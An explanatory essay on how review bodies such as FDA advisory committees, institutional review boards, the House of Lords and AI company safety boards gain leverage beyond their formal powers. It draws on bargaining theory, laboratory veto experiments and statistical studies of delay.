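# How review bodies gain leverage beyond their formal powers to block products, and the limits of that leverage

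## What review bodies may formally do, and what leverage beyond that means

A review body is a board, committee, chamber or agency that examines what another organisation proposes to do. Medicines regulators consult review bodies, universities need their consent for experiments on people, and in some parliaments the upper house works as one. Some artificial intelligence (AI) companies have also set them up. A review body's formal powers are what a law, charter or contract says it may do. These powers are usually narrow, such as giving an opinion on a drug or turning down one experiment.

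Some of these bodies have nevertheless held up an organisation's whole programme, or won changes on matters that nobody had asked them to review. They did it with leverage, which is the ability to change a decision by giving the organisation something to lose if it refuses, whatever formal power the body has. A body that has leverage may not keep it, since the organisation may find a way round it in time. Nor is the body necessarily entitled to use it, because a tactic that works well can still be an abuse of office.

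### Formal powers, from advice to refusal

The weakest formal power is to advise. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, has 50 technical and scientific advisory committees and panels, but it makes the final decision on every matter they consider. The FDA says it generally follows their recommendations, though it has no legal duty to.

A body that can demand information is somewhat stronger. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, can subpoena witnesses and records. But it is not a regulator, and *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, a Congressional Research Service report, notes that the board cannot make anyone carry out its recommendations.

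The House of Lords, Britain's unelected upper chamber, can delay most bills but can no longer veto them. According to the UK Parliament, the Parliament Act 1911 replaced the veto with a delay of up to two years, except for bills to prolong the life of a Parliament, and a 1949 Act cut the delay to one year. The limit is one month for bills that raise taxes or spend public money.

Other bodies can attach conditions to their approval. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms and broadcasting regulator, must judge whether a merger of companies it supervises serves the public interest, and it may approve the merger with conditions. A 2018 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls such standards "an open-ended invitation" to bargain for more than the law provides.

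Institutional review boards, the committees that vet research on human subjects in the United States, have the strongest formal power a review body can hold, the power to block. The federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, let a board approve a study, require modifications to it or disapprove it. A companion rule, *Review by institution*, bars university or hospital officials from approving a study that the board has not approved, though they may reject one that it has.

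A veto is the power to stop a proposal without the power to write the alternative. Political scientists call anyone who holds one a veto player. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo, and argued that change becomes less likely as veto players multiply and their aims diverge.

Real bodies often hold several of these powers at once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, under which the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and require reports from management, and the board can reverse management's decisions. Few AI companies have anything comparable. Nine of the twelve in that evaluation scored 10 per cent or less for oversight by a board-level risk committee.

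Some writers on AI hold that only the power to stop counts. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control so that it excludes warning, auditing and publishing, and observes that outsiders at most AI laboratories can do those things but cannot stop anything. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) treats ethics statements and similar documents as reputational signals unless a veto backs them. In its small model, *n* actors share responsibility for a decision, and each coordinates with the rest with probability *α*. The enforceable share of responsibility is then *α*^(*n*−1)/*n*, or about 13 per cent at the default values (six actors, *α* = 0.95). The model simply sets the share at 100 per cent when there is a veto, so the comparison restates the paper's view more than it tests it.

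The record of at least one advisory body is hard to reconcile with this bleak picture. According to the opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing in the mid-2000s, the NTSB had made 12,000 safety recommendations since the 1960s, and regulators and the transport industry had adopted more than 82 per cent of them. The figure is old, and it doesn't show how many of those changes would have happened anyway or how often the board asked only for what it expected to get. Still, the board seems to have got most of what it asked for without the power to force anyone to act.

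### Leverage, persuasion and authority

Review bodies can influence organisations beyond their formal powers partly through persuasion. If accident investigators convince an airline that a valve is dangerous, the airline replaces it because it has learned something, and nobody has attached a penalty to refusing. Leverage, by contrast, is "power rooted in consequences", as Kirgis (2014) defines it in *Bargaining with Consequences*. Kirgis divides it into positive leverage, roughly the power to supply something the other side wants, and negative leverage, roughly the power to leave the other side worse off. A reviewer's consent can look like either, depending on whether the organisation regards approval as a favour or as something it is owed.

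The political theorist Jon Elster draws the same line between arguing and bargaining. *Argumentative hypocrisy and constituent debates* summarises his distinction as judging arguments by whether they are valid, and threats and promises by whether they are credible. A threat can therefore work even if it is a bad argument, as long as the other side believes it.

Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, also separates threats, which concern something the speaker controls, from warnings, which concern something the speaker does not. In the Polish talks of 1989, government negotiators took care to warn the opposition that Soviet troops might intervene, and never threatened to bring them in. A reviewer who says that the courts will punish a decision is giving a warning, while one who says "I will resign over this" is making a threat. Negotiators have a reason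 to blur the two, and Elster finds that they commonly rephrase their threats as warnings.

Leverage also differs from legal authority, though this boundary is less clear. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss succeeds, she chooses for herself. If only the subordinate succeeds, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because her own guess might be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases.

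If a reviewer is in the subordinate's place, and managers understand the case one time in five while the reviewer does nine times in ten, the reviewer in effect decides 72 per cent of the time without any formal power. Overwork and urgent deadlines raise that share because they leave managers less time to learn. This is influence, but not leverage as defined above, because the managers defer out of their own interest and only while the two sides want broadly similar things. It becomes leverage once the reviewer can impose consequences on them for going ahead, for example by publishing the findings.

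### One board, one power

A review body can have more leverage than its formal powers give it. For example, suppose a software company sets up a five-member review board whose only power under its charter is to refuse the public release of a product. The board cannot order changes, set budgets or examine private sales.

The company plans to sell an unreleased product privately to a chain of hospitals, and the board has no veto over the sale. Its members think the product is unsafe, and they tell the chief executive that they will resign together and publish their reasons. The hospitals' insurer hears of the dispute and gets nervous, and the company drops the sale. In practice, the board has stopped a product without a formal veto. Gehlbach's textbook chapter *Veto Players* allows for this, noting that vetoes can come from a constitution or arise through the political process, as when a party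 joins a coalition and the government can no longer act without it.

Next, the board refuses to approve the release of a basic system that three later products depend on. The company has already rented the computers and hired the sales staff for all four. The refusal formally covers only the basic system, but it also holds up the three later products.

Finally, the board might have no complaint about a product but withhold consent until the company spends $5 million on extra testing staff, a matter outside the charter. This is linkage, which means making consent on one matter depend on a concession on another. If each week of delay costs the company $2 million, holding out for three weeks costs more than giving in. The Cato Institute article calls this practice "regulatory leveraging" when government agencies do it, and attributes it to their control over something a firm needs, such as a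 licence or approval of a merger. *Regulating in the Shadows* (Allison et al., 2017), which is critical of the practice, describes it as agencies using indirect means to get results they have no authority to require.

How much the board can win depends heavily on what happens if the two sides do not agree. Under this charter, there is no release. If the charter instead let a release go ahead after 30 days unless the shareholders upheld the refusal, delay could cost the company a little under $9 million at most. The board might still get its testing staff, but the company would have no reason to grant it anything worth $15 million.

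### Where leverage comes from

The board in this example draws on several sources of leverage at once, which are worth distinguishing in real disputes. The most reliable is control of a mandatory step. A hospital cannot lawfully start a drug trial that its review board has refused, so the board can block the trial without persuading or frightening anyone.

Delay gives a reviewer leverage only when it harms the organisation more than it harms the reviewer. Elster counts time and the ability to hold out among the resources that make threats credible. For example, a one-year delay may defeat a bill that a government needs before an election, but may only be a nuisance if the government can pass the bill later.

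A reviewer who understands a product better than its managers do has an advantage, but many reviewers learn only what the organisation chooses to show them. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found this weakness in OpenAI's arrangements at the time, where the board depended on groups whose members the chief executive appointed for its knowledge of risks.

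Public credibility matters most to bodies that can only advise. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists ways a board with no legal power could press a company, such as publishing its decisions to provoke an outcry. This tactic works only if the public trusts the board and the company cares what the public thinks.

A weak body may also have allies with stronger powers. An ethics board can take its findings to the board of directors, which can replace senior managers. Elster recounts that a delegate from a small state told the 1787 US constitutional convention that the small states would find "some foreign ally" if the large states dissolved the union, though he insisted that he did not mean to intimidate anyone.

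Reviewers can also threaten to resign. Schuett and colleagues extend this idea to employees, whose departure could badly hurt a company that struggles to replace them. But reviewers can carry out the threat only once, and doing so removes critics from the organisation.

### What limits it

The main limit on this leverage is that the organisation can bypass the reviewer by ignoring it, replacing its members, abolishing it or changing its rules. If the software company can amend its charter in two weeks, the board can delay a product by at most two weeks. Schuett and colleagues point out that senior management or the directors can disband an internal ethics board at their discretion. Even a contract with an external board gives less protection than it seems to, because a company that defies the board's binding decision faces, at worst, liability for breach of contract.

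Reviewers can also lose from a standoff, in which each side waits for the other to give way while losses grow. They may lose their posts, their reputation for fairness or a product that they think useful. An organisation that knows this can wait for the reviewers to give way.

Law limits what a reviewer may ask for. Courts in some fields require a nexus, a connection between the reason for a review and the condition it imposes. This connection also helps in judging whether a demand is legitimate. In *Governance by Shakedown*, a critique of the Trump administration's dealings with companies, universities and foreign governments, Pollack (2026) argues that the wider the gap between the stated reason and the concession demanded, the further an official has moved from ordinary law enforcement. By that test, the invented board could more defensibly demand extra testing staff than the cancellation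 of an unrelated contract. But Pollack also finds that unlawful pressure often succeeds, because the harm is immediate and courts take months to act.

Conventions, unwritten rules that officials follow although no court enforces them, can protect a reviewer or restrain one. Elster gives an example of protection. The US constitution does not mention the independence of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, but politicians who interfered with it would suffer heavy political damage. In Britain, a convention restrained the House of Lords from interfering in tax and spending. According to the Institute for Government, after the Lords blocked the 1909 budget, the 1911 Act turned that convention into law and also removed the Lords' veto.

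Designers of new bodies sometimes try to limit leverage in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board that could refuse to let a government-scale AI project train a large model. The paper would confine the board to technical safety as far as possible, partly to keep it from accumulating power over strategy. That may not be enough, judging by the invented board, whose charter was also narrow.

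### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models show what follows if people behave as the models assume, but Elster cautions that in a crisis people often act out of fear and anger instead. Experiments can test the assumptions, though usually with small stakes. Statistics across many bills or applications can show how often review coincides with delay or change, but Tsebelis notes that counts of amendments miss the bills a government altered beforehand because it expected opposition. Case histories capture some of that private manoeuvring, but they mostly cover famous disputes. A court ruling establishes what a reviewer may lawfully demand, which can be far from what reviewers get. A charter is evidence only of formal power. According to the Cato Institute article, which criticises linkage, nobody knows how often agencies use it or how well it works.

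## Bargaining theory and laboratory tests of it

A review body that threatens to block a product is bargaining, even if its charter calls the process something else. Theorists have modelled how the outcome depends on who makes the offer, who loses less by waiting, who will accept a greater risk of a breakdown, and whether the two sides will meet again. The imaginary software company and its review board can illustrate each factor with invented numbers.

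### Who makes the offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) showed how officials can get voters to approve a larger budget than most of them want. In the model, an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no money at all. An official who wants to spend as much as possible and knows the voters' preferences will propose the largest budget that half the voters like at least as much as the fallback.

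A worse fallback therefore leads to a bigger budget. Romer and Rosenthal point to Oregon, where a school district could raise an amount based on its 1916 spending, plus 6 per cent a year, without a vote. In many districts that amount was zero, so a "no" vote could leave the schools without money. The model implies that those districts would spend more than similar ones with a generous base, but Romer and Rosenthal had not yet tested this when they published. They also found that most voters might be better off if officials could levy some tax without asking them, because officials could then no longer threaten them with the loss of their schools.

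Like many review bodies, the voters in this model have no power except a veto. Suppose safeguards are measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and the company wants to release its product at 2 while the board wants 8. The board is indifferent between no release and a release at 5, and the company is indifferent between no release and a release at 9. If the company makes the offer, it will offer 5, the lowest number the board will accept. If the board makes the offer, it can get its preferred 8, because the company would accept up to 9.

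At 5 the board is no better off than if it had blocked the product. Its veto has moved the company up from 2, but the company keeps all the gains from agreement. A different fallback changes the result. If the board's members come to think that hospitals badly need the product, so that no release is only as good for the board as a release at 3, the company can offer only 3. If the company finds another country to sell in, so that no release is only as bad for the company as a release at 6, the board can get no more than 6 even when it makes the offer.

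A board can also try to dictate the terms without making the offer, by announcing that it will approve nothing below 8. But if the company then offers 6, the board would rather accept than block. The announcement works only if the company believes that the board would refuse anyway. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to make such a threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming (or being) irrational. A board could bind itself by getting the threshold written into its charter. Publishing the threshold would be a kind of forfeit, since the board would lose face by backing down.

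The model also assumes that the company knows the board's limit. A company that doesn't know it may offer 4 to a board that needs 5, and the two lose a release that both wanted. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, review the literature based on this core model, much of it about presidents and legislatures.

### Who can afford to wait

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) describes two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money and must wait one round after each refusal. Each player has a discount factor, which is the fraction of its value that a sum keeps if it arrives one round later. A player with a factor of 0.99 is therefore more patient than one with a factor of 0.90.

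In equilibrium, each proposer offers the other side exactly what that side could get by refusing and waiting. The company's discount factor is *c* and the board's is *b*. The company keeps a share *x* when it proposes, and the board keeps a share *y* when it proposes. If the board refuses, it can get *y* a round later, which is worth *by* to it now. The company must therefore offer the board *by*, so 1 − *x* = *by*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = *cx*. Solving the two equations gives *x* = (1 − *b*)/(1 − *bc*).

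If the company's discount factor is 0.90 and the board's is 0.99, the company, proposing first, keeps (1 − 0.99)/(1 − 0.90 × 0.99), or about 9 per cent of the gains from release, and the board gets the rest. If the two swapped discount factors, the company would keep 92 per cent. If both had 0.99, it would keep just over half. Making the first offer matters very little here compared with being able to wait.

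Rubinstein also solved a version in which each side pays a fixed cost for every round of bargaining. The result is even more lopsided. However small the difference in costs, the side with the lower cost gets the whole sum if it proposes first and nearly all of it if it proposes second.

The model reaches these extreme results by leaving a lot out. In the model, both sides can work out how a long wait would end, so they agree on the first offer. This means the model cannot explain why real standoffs last for weeks. A likely reason is that neither side knows how badly the delay hurts the other. The model also leaves out any way for the company to proceed without the board.

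Delay costs more when other work depends on the disputed item. In *Repeated bargaining*, a model that builds on Rubinstein's, new sums of money keep arriving, and any that arrive while the two players are still disputing an earlier sum are lost. The software company was in roughly this position when its board refused the basic system behind three later products. If the system and the three products would each earn $1 million a week, the dispute can cost the company $4 million a week, though the board also loses if its members want the later products to exist.

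### Who will run the greater risk

Waiting does gradual damage, but a dispute can also end in a sudden disaster for both sides, such as the loss of the company's largest customer. Brinkmanship means raising the risk of such a disaster to make the other side yield. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, explains why this can work even when nobody would believe a threat to cause the disaster deliberately. A party can start something it does not fully control and leave the rest to chance. In Elster's terms, its threat then becomes partly a warning.

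The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen worked out in 1930 how much risk a bargainer should accept, and Ellsberg later applied the idea to threats. A party that stands firm will either win or suffer a breakdown. Standing firm is worthwhile as long as the chance of a breakdown, multiplied by the loss from a breakdown, is less than the loss from yielding, with both losses measured against winning. The most risk the party will tolerate, its critical risk, is therefore the loss from yielding divided by the loss from a breakdown. Under Zeuthen's rule, the party with the lower critical risk gives way.

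Suppose that, compared with winning, the company would lose 10 by yielding and 100 if the talks broke down. It will tolerate a risk of breakdown of up to 10 per cent. The board would lose 10 by yielding and 50 if the talks broke down, so it will tolerate a risk of up to 20 per cent. The company yields because it will tolerate less risk.

If a breakdown would instead ruin the company and end the safety research that the board's members care about, their loss from it rises from 40 to 190. Their critical risk falls to 10/200, or 5 per cent, and the board yields, although nothing has changed in the charter or on the company's side. A reviewer is therefore stronger in this kind of contest when it has little to lose, and attachment to the organisation can weaken it.

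In a model with similar logic by the economist Eric Rasmusen, the side with the bigger share loses more if bargaining breaks down, so it has less reason to be tough. If that holds for review bodies, a board that keeps winning concessions may become more cautious because it has more to lose.

The outcome is harder to predict when the two sides misjudge each other. Suppose the board would lose 40 from a breakdown, but the company believes the board would lose 190. The company then expects the board to give way once the risk reaches 5 per cent, while the board expects the company to give way at 10. Both let the risk climb, and the breakdown may come before either yields. Each side also has a motive to understate how much it would mind a breakdown. Ellsberg thought estimates of payoffs and risks were too subjective for logic to supply an answer to blackmail, and he called finding one an art.

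### Whether there will be a next time

Many review bodies deal with the same organisation repeatedly. If a board uses its veto to extract as much as it can, the company may retaliate by showing it fewer documents or consulting it later. In the standard model of repeated games, the board weighs the gain against this loss. Let *g* be the board's one-time gain from pressing its advantage, *v* the influence it then loses in every later round, and *δ* its discount factor. The lost influence is worth *δv* in the next round, *δ*²*v* in the one after that, and so on, which adds up to *δv*/(1 − *δ*). The board does at least as well by holding back when *g* ≤ *δv*/(1 − *δ*).

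Suppose *g* is 25 and *v* is 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the influence at stake is worth 36, so the board does better to show restraint. With a factor of 0.8, that influence is worth only 16, and the board does better to take its 25 now. Restraint is the better choice when the factor is above about 0.86.

The discount factor in this model must also account for the chance that there will be no next round. Suppose a board with a factor of 0.9 learns that there is a one-in-five chance the company will abolish it before each new round. The factor drops to 0.72, and future influence is worth only about 10. So a company that hints at abolishing its board may make the board more aggressive. Members whose terms are about to end may become more aggressive for much the same reason.

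The board's restraint also depends on the company being willing to retaliate. If the board's advice saves the company from expensive mistakes, cutting the board out would hurt the company too, so the members may guess that it won't happen. But if the company gives in now, the board learns that threats work and may ask for more next time. Holding out can therefore make sense for a company with many products still to be reviewed, even when it looks irrational for the product in dispute.

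Repeated games usually have many equilibria, and mutual hostility is often among them. The inequality shows when a habit of self-restraint could last, as some constitutional conventions have, but it does not predict that one will develop.

### The ceiling on demands

The company's other options set a simpler limit. When the board makes a demand, the company can grant it, wait until the board gives up or its power lapses, or bypass the board. It will grant the demand only if it would lose less by doing so than by either alternative, so the most the board can extract is what the company would lose by waiting or by bypassing the board, whichever is less.

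Suppose the board can hold out for 12 weeks and each week costs the company $5 million, so waiting would cost $60 million. If the company can replace the board for $25 million, the ceiling falls to $25 million. That cost could include three weeks of delay while the company recruits new members, plus $10 million in legal fees and lost customers. If replacing the board cost $80 million, the ceiling would stay at $60 million because waiting would be cheaper.

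A bypass can also fail. Suppose a court has an even chance of reinstating the old board, in which case the company must still wait out the 12 weeks. The expected cost of trying is then $25 million plus half of $60 million, or $55 million. In this example, an even chance of protection in court more than doubles what the board can demand, without changing its formal powers.

The ceiling applies to the total the company expects to pay, not only to the current demand. A demand for $10 million is well below the $25 million ceiling. But if the company expects the same demand with each of its next five products, paying $25 million once to be rid of the board would cost much less. The settlement may also be far below the ceiling, depending on each side's patience and tolerance for risk, and on who makes the offer.

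Shepsle and Weingast's *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* describes the same weakness in legislative committees. A committee can try to block a bill by not acting on it, but other members can use a discharge petition to take the bill out of its hands, and they can amend what the committee proposes. The paper concludes that the powers to block and propose are not enough to explain why committees are powerful.

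### One-off bargains in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the fallback, the cost of delay and the voting rule, and can see whether people do what the models predict. Many of the experiments use a game that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. A randomly chosen member of a committee proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the others vote on the proposal. If it fails, the money loses some of its value and a proposer is again chosen at random.

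Winter's *Voting and Vetoing* (1996) analyses committees in which one member has a veto. It finds that when members lose nothing from delay, those without a veto get nothing in every equilibrium. The veto player's share falls as members lose more from delay.

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, tested this theory by comparing three-member committees with and without a veto player. Sung's (2007) dissertation on the same work, *Essays on veto bargaining games*, reports that after each failed proposal the money shrank by 50 per cent in "urgent" committees and by 5 per cent in the others.

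The theory gives specific predictions for three members with equal chances of proposing. When someone else proposes, a veto player can hold out for about 80 per cent of the money if delay costs little, but only about 21 per cent if it costs a lot. When the veto player proposes, the predicted shares are 92 and 86 per cent respectively. The theory also predicts that the first proposal always passes.

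In laboratory experiments, committees with a veto player took longer to agree than those without one, especially when delay cost little. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of the field, most of the difference arose because members without a veto could not get their first proposals passed. Veto players who proposed got larger shares than other proposers, though smaller than the theory predicts. Kagel and colleagues also found that members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than veto players.

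The survey describes a further treatment that separated the veto from the right to propose, and the veto mattered more. Sung still thinks that holding both gives a player too much power, and suggests limiting veto players' right to propose, for example by not letting them chair committees. That advice is consistent with the gap between 5 and 8 in the safeguards illustration. Applied to a review body, it would let the board refuse a safety plan but not draft one, which could do more harm than good if the board knows more about safety than the company does.

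These experiments differ from a dispute over a dangerous product in two important ways. The players divided money, so nobody had to judge whether anything was safe, and the other members could not dismiss the veto player. The results are therefore evidence of what a veto is worth while it lasts, but not of how long an organisation will tolerate it.

Other experiments have examined the assumptions one at a time. The theory predicts voting well. According to the survey, about 90 per cent of votes in an experiment by Fréchette and Vespa (2017) followed the predicted rule of accepting any share at least as large as the voter could expect from continuing to bargain.

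The theory predicts the effects of patience less accurately. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, by Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, found that discounting pushed behaviour in the predicted direction but had a much smaller effect than predicted, and that members refused small shares that they should have accepted under the theory. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the two players unequal discount factors, found that learning and fairness affected the outcome alongside rational calculation, and that players were biased towards refusing unequal offers. So a company in the position of the one that keeps 9 per cent would probably keep a good deal more against a real opponent, if only because people in its place tend to reject such offers out of resentment.

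When everyone's consent is necessary, the fallback matters, in theory, as Romer and Rosenthal's model suggests. *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2018) shows that under a unanimity rule, a player's equilibrium payoff rises with what that player would receive if the talks broke down. Under majority rule, a good fallback can hurt a player, because the others may prefer a partner who will accept less. It can likewise hurt a reviewer whose consent is only one of several possible routes to approval.

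The strength of a veto may matter more to the person who faces it than to the person who holds it. *Why do People Veto?* (2000) varied how much power a rejection carried in a game where one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. Proposers feared a stronger veto more, while responders cared about having a veto but not about how strong it was. If companies react as the proposers did, a board could gain some leverage from a veto that looks more powerful than its members think it is.

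Communication also changes the results. In a committee that requires unanimity, every member in effect has a veto, and such committees are slow to agree when their members cannot communicate. The survey reports that when Agranov and Tergiman (2019) let members of these committees message each other, the members agreed sooner and on more equal terms. Most of the messages were public, and many were about fairness. Reviewers and companies often talk, so experiments without communication may exaggerate how much delay a veto causes.

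### When each agreement becomes the next fallback

In the experiments on one-off bargains, the game ends once the committee divides its money. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studied committees that meet again, where the last round's division stays in force until the committee replaces it, as a law or safety standard would. A new division needs the votes of the veto player and at least one of the two other members.

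This lets the veto player gain a little at a time. Suppose the veto player has 20 of 60 units, and the other two members have 35 and 5. The veto player proposes 40 for itself, 20 for the poorer member and nothing for the richer one. The poorer member gains 15 and votes yes. Next time, the member with nothing will accept almost any offer, so the veto player can propose 55 for itself and 5 for that member. The veto player can also block any cut to its own share. Patient members slow the process by asking for more in return for each concession, because they see that it weakens them later. Even so, Nunnari proved that there is always an equilibrium in which the veto player ends up with almost everything.

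He tested the model on 96 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego. In each round, groups of three divided 60 units, worth $2 in total. A die roll after every round decided whether the game would continue. The chance of continuing was three in four in half of the sessions and one in two in the others. The higher chance in effect made players more patient.

The veto players' average share rose over time in both the patient and the impatient groups, but more slowly in the patient ones. Once a veto player held at least two thirds of the money, they still did after the next round 98 per cent of the time in the patient groups and 97 per cent in the impatient ones. On average, the other members' proposals gave the veto player slightly less than before, but the ones that passed gave the veto player about 4 units more in the patient groups and 7 more in the impatient ones.

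Players were slower to abandon fair divisions than theory predicts. In theory, they should immediately replace a roughly equal split with one that excludes a member. In the laboratory, roughly equal splits survived from one round to the next 80 per cent of the time among patient players and 55 per cent among impatient ones. Divisions that mainly favoured the two members without a veto were also much more likely to survive in the patient groups.

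*Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* (Sethi and Verriest, 2025) may help to explain this. Its later model has a similar set-up but requires that no group of players could do better by agreeing on a different plan. The members without a veto then protect each other, provided they are patient and start with large shares. Managers who expect to face the same reviewer for years might likewise refuse deals that win the reviewer one department's support at another's expense.

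In Nunnari's model, a veto player with less power to propose gains share more slowly, and one with no power to propose stays at its starting share. He did not test this in the laboratory, where he varied only patience. His laboratory games were also short, with the longest lasting 13 rounds.

A review body's bargaining position depends largely on whether the concessions it wins stay in force. If a company agrees to a permanent testing team that it cannot shrink without the board's consent, the board can ask for something more in the next negotiation, but if the company agrees to pay for the team for only one year, the board has to win the same concession again.

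### Bargaining up to a deadline

Companies and reviewers often negotiate against a fixed deadline, such as a product launch. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) studied the timing of agreements in experiments where pairs of people bargained, within a time limit, over how to divide lottery tickets for a prize. A large share of the agreements came in the last seconds. The terms varied a good deal from one experiment to another, but this rush at the end was much the same. Court cases show a similar pattern. Williams (1983) found that 70 per cent of the cases in one sample settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 per cent on the day of the trial.

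One explanation for last-minute agreements is that both sides want to make the final offer. If neither side loses anything by waiting until the deadline, whoever speaks last can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so both have a reason to hold back. They may also hold back to look tough. It is hard to tell from the timing alone who had the leverage, because a board that consents just before a launch may have just won its concession or may have backed down.

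Waiting until the last moment is also risky. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (Karagözoğlu and Kocher, 2019) compared bargainers under different amounts of time pressure. Their opening proposals, concessions and, on the whole, settlements were very similar. But under more pressure, fewer pairs settled on an equal split and more failed to agree at all. Failures rose most among pairs whose first proposals conflicted most sharply. A reviewer that opens with an extreme demand shortly before a launch therefore runs a real risk of getting no agreement, even if both sides would have accepted something in between.

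## Statistical studies of delay and review

Researchers who study review bodies outside the laboratory usually have only public records, such as votes, dates and final decisions. They can count hundreds of cases, but the counts alone don't show what the reviewers changed.

### Concessions that leave no record

Suppose the imaginary software company develops 100 products, and its board would object to 40 of them. The managers foresee 25 of the objections and fix those products before submitting them. The board objects to the other 15 and gets 6 of them changed. Anyone working from the board's minutes will credit it with changing 6 products, although it led to changes in 31.

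The undercount gets worse as the board becomes more formidable, because managers who expect to lose have more reason to give way in advance. The minutes of a board that never objects don't show whether it is a rubber stamp or whether managers fear it too much to test it.

Another problem is that reviewers choose when to delay. Suppose the board delays 10 products on which an outside expert supports it. The company gives way on 7, as it would have done without any delay. On 10 other products no expert supports the board, so it objects without delaying them, and the company gives way on 2. Delay appears to raise the board's success rate from 20 to 70 per cent, although it had no effect. If the board instead delayed only when managers were most stubborn, delay could appear to have no effect even if it worked.

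Unrecorded concessions therefore make a reviewer look weaker than it is, while the choice of when to delay can distort the result either way.

### The European Parliament's power to delay

In the European Union's consultation procedure, the Commission (the EU's executive) proposes a law, the European Parliament gives an opinion, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decides. The Council may ignore the opinion but must wait for it, and the EU's court has enforced this requirement. According to the University of Portsmouth, Parliament has no veto under this procedure and cannot withhold its opinion permanently.

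*The Power to Delay* (Kardasheva, 2009) examined all 925 proposals that completed the procedure between May 1999 and April 2007 and found that Parliament could substantially influence the final laws by delaying. Its success depended partly on the Commission's support and the type of issue in dispute.

Delay could work because it often hurt the Council more than Parliament. Voters tend to blame their national governments for European policies they dislike, and the government chairing the Council has only six months to show results. The Commission's support matters partly because, if the Commission writes Parliament's amendment into its own proposal, the Council generally needs unanimity to remove it.

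Parliament may have held back its opinion mostly in disputes it was already likely to win, which would exaggerate the effect of delay. Kardasheva accounted for the Commission's support, which addresses the most obvious version of the problem, but it is much harder to observe whether governments were privately ready to give way.

Anticipation biases the result in the other direction. If the Commission drafted a proposal with Parliament's likely objections in mind, or the Council conceded early to avoid a wait, the record shows only a law that passed smoothly. The study is therefore better at showing that a body with only a right to be heard can win changes by waiting than at measuring how much a typical delay achieved. The EU now uses the procedure in only a few areas, such as competition law, so Parliament has fewer opinions to withhold.

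### Defeats in the House of Lords

The House of Lords is stronger than a parliament with only a right to be consulted, because it can amend bills as well as delay them. Researchers often measure its influence by counting government defeats, which are Lords votes that the government loses, usually on amendments it opposes. The House of Commons can then reverse the changes, and the bill goes back and forth until the two houses agree.

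Russell and Sciara (2008), in *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords*, studied what happened to government defeats in the Lords after a 1999 reform left no party with an overall majority there. They found that the Commons did not routinely reverse these defeats. In many cases, often on key policies, the Lords got much of what it wanted.

A government that could eventually win may still prefer to give way. Reversing a defeat takes up parliamentary time, and a long dispute gives the government's own MPs more chances to rebel. Overriding the Lords completely takes about a year, which is a long delay to accept for the sake of one clause of a bill.

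Russell and Sciara also found that the size of the majority against the government did not significantly affect whether the Lords won. The quality of the argument or the mood in the Commons may matter more. But the largest majorities may form against the bills that ministers are most determined to pass, which would hide any effect of size.

Some government defeats in the Lords achieve little. *What happens when the Lords defeat the Government?* (Ridley-Castle, 2024), an article for the Electoral Reform Society, a campaign group, describes a bill to let the government deport some migrants to Rwanda. The government lost repeated votes in the Lords, including all seven in one round, but the bill still became law in April 2024.

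Other concessions don't appear in a count of defeats. Westminster Brief's *Employment Rights Bill* reproduces a December 2025 debate in which a minister listed what the government had done after hearing from the Lords. It had amended the bill on zero-hours contracts, seasonal work and trade union ballots, and had made promises outside the bill about workers' right to be accompanied. Someone comparing defeats with the final Act would miss the promises, and might credit the amendments to the government alone. But the minister's list doesn't prove that the Lords had influence, since a minister who wants to end a dispute has a reason to flatter the other side.

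Counts of government defeats in the House of Lords omit disputes in which ministers compromise before a vote. The defeats that are counted come disproportionately from disputes in which ministers refused to move, so the share of defeats that survive understates the chamber's influence. But peers also choose which issues to contest, and under the Salisbury convention they do not vote down bills that the governing party promised in its manifesto. If they mostly press points on which ministers are already vulnerable, the survival rate overstates what they could win by defeating the government more often.

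### FDA advisers and the agency's decisions

The FDA's advisory committees usually vote in public, which lets researchers compare their advice with what the agency did next. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22 per cent of the time. In three quarters of those cases, the committee had voted in favour and the agency took a more restrictive action.

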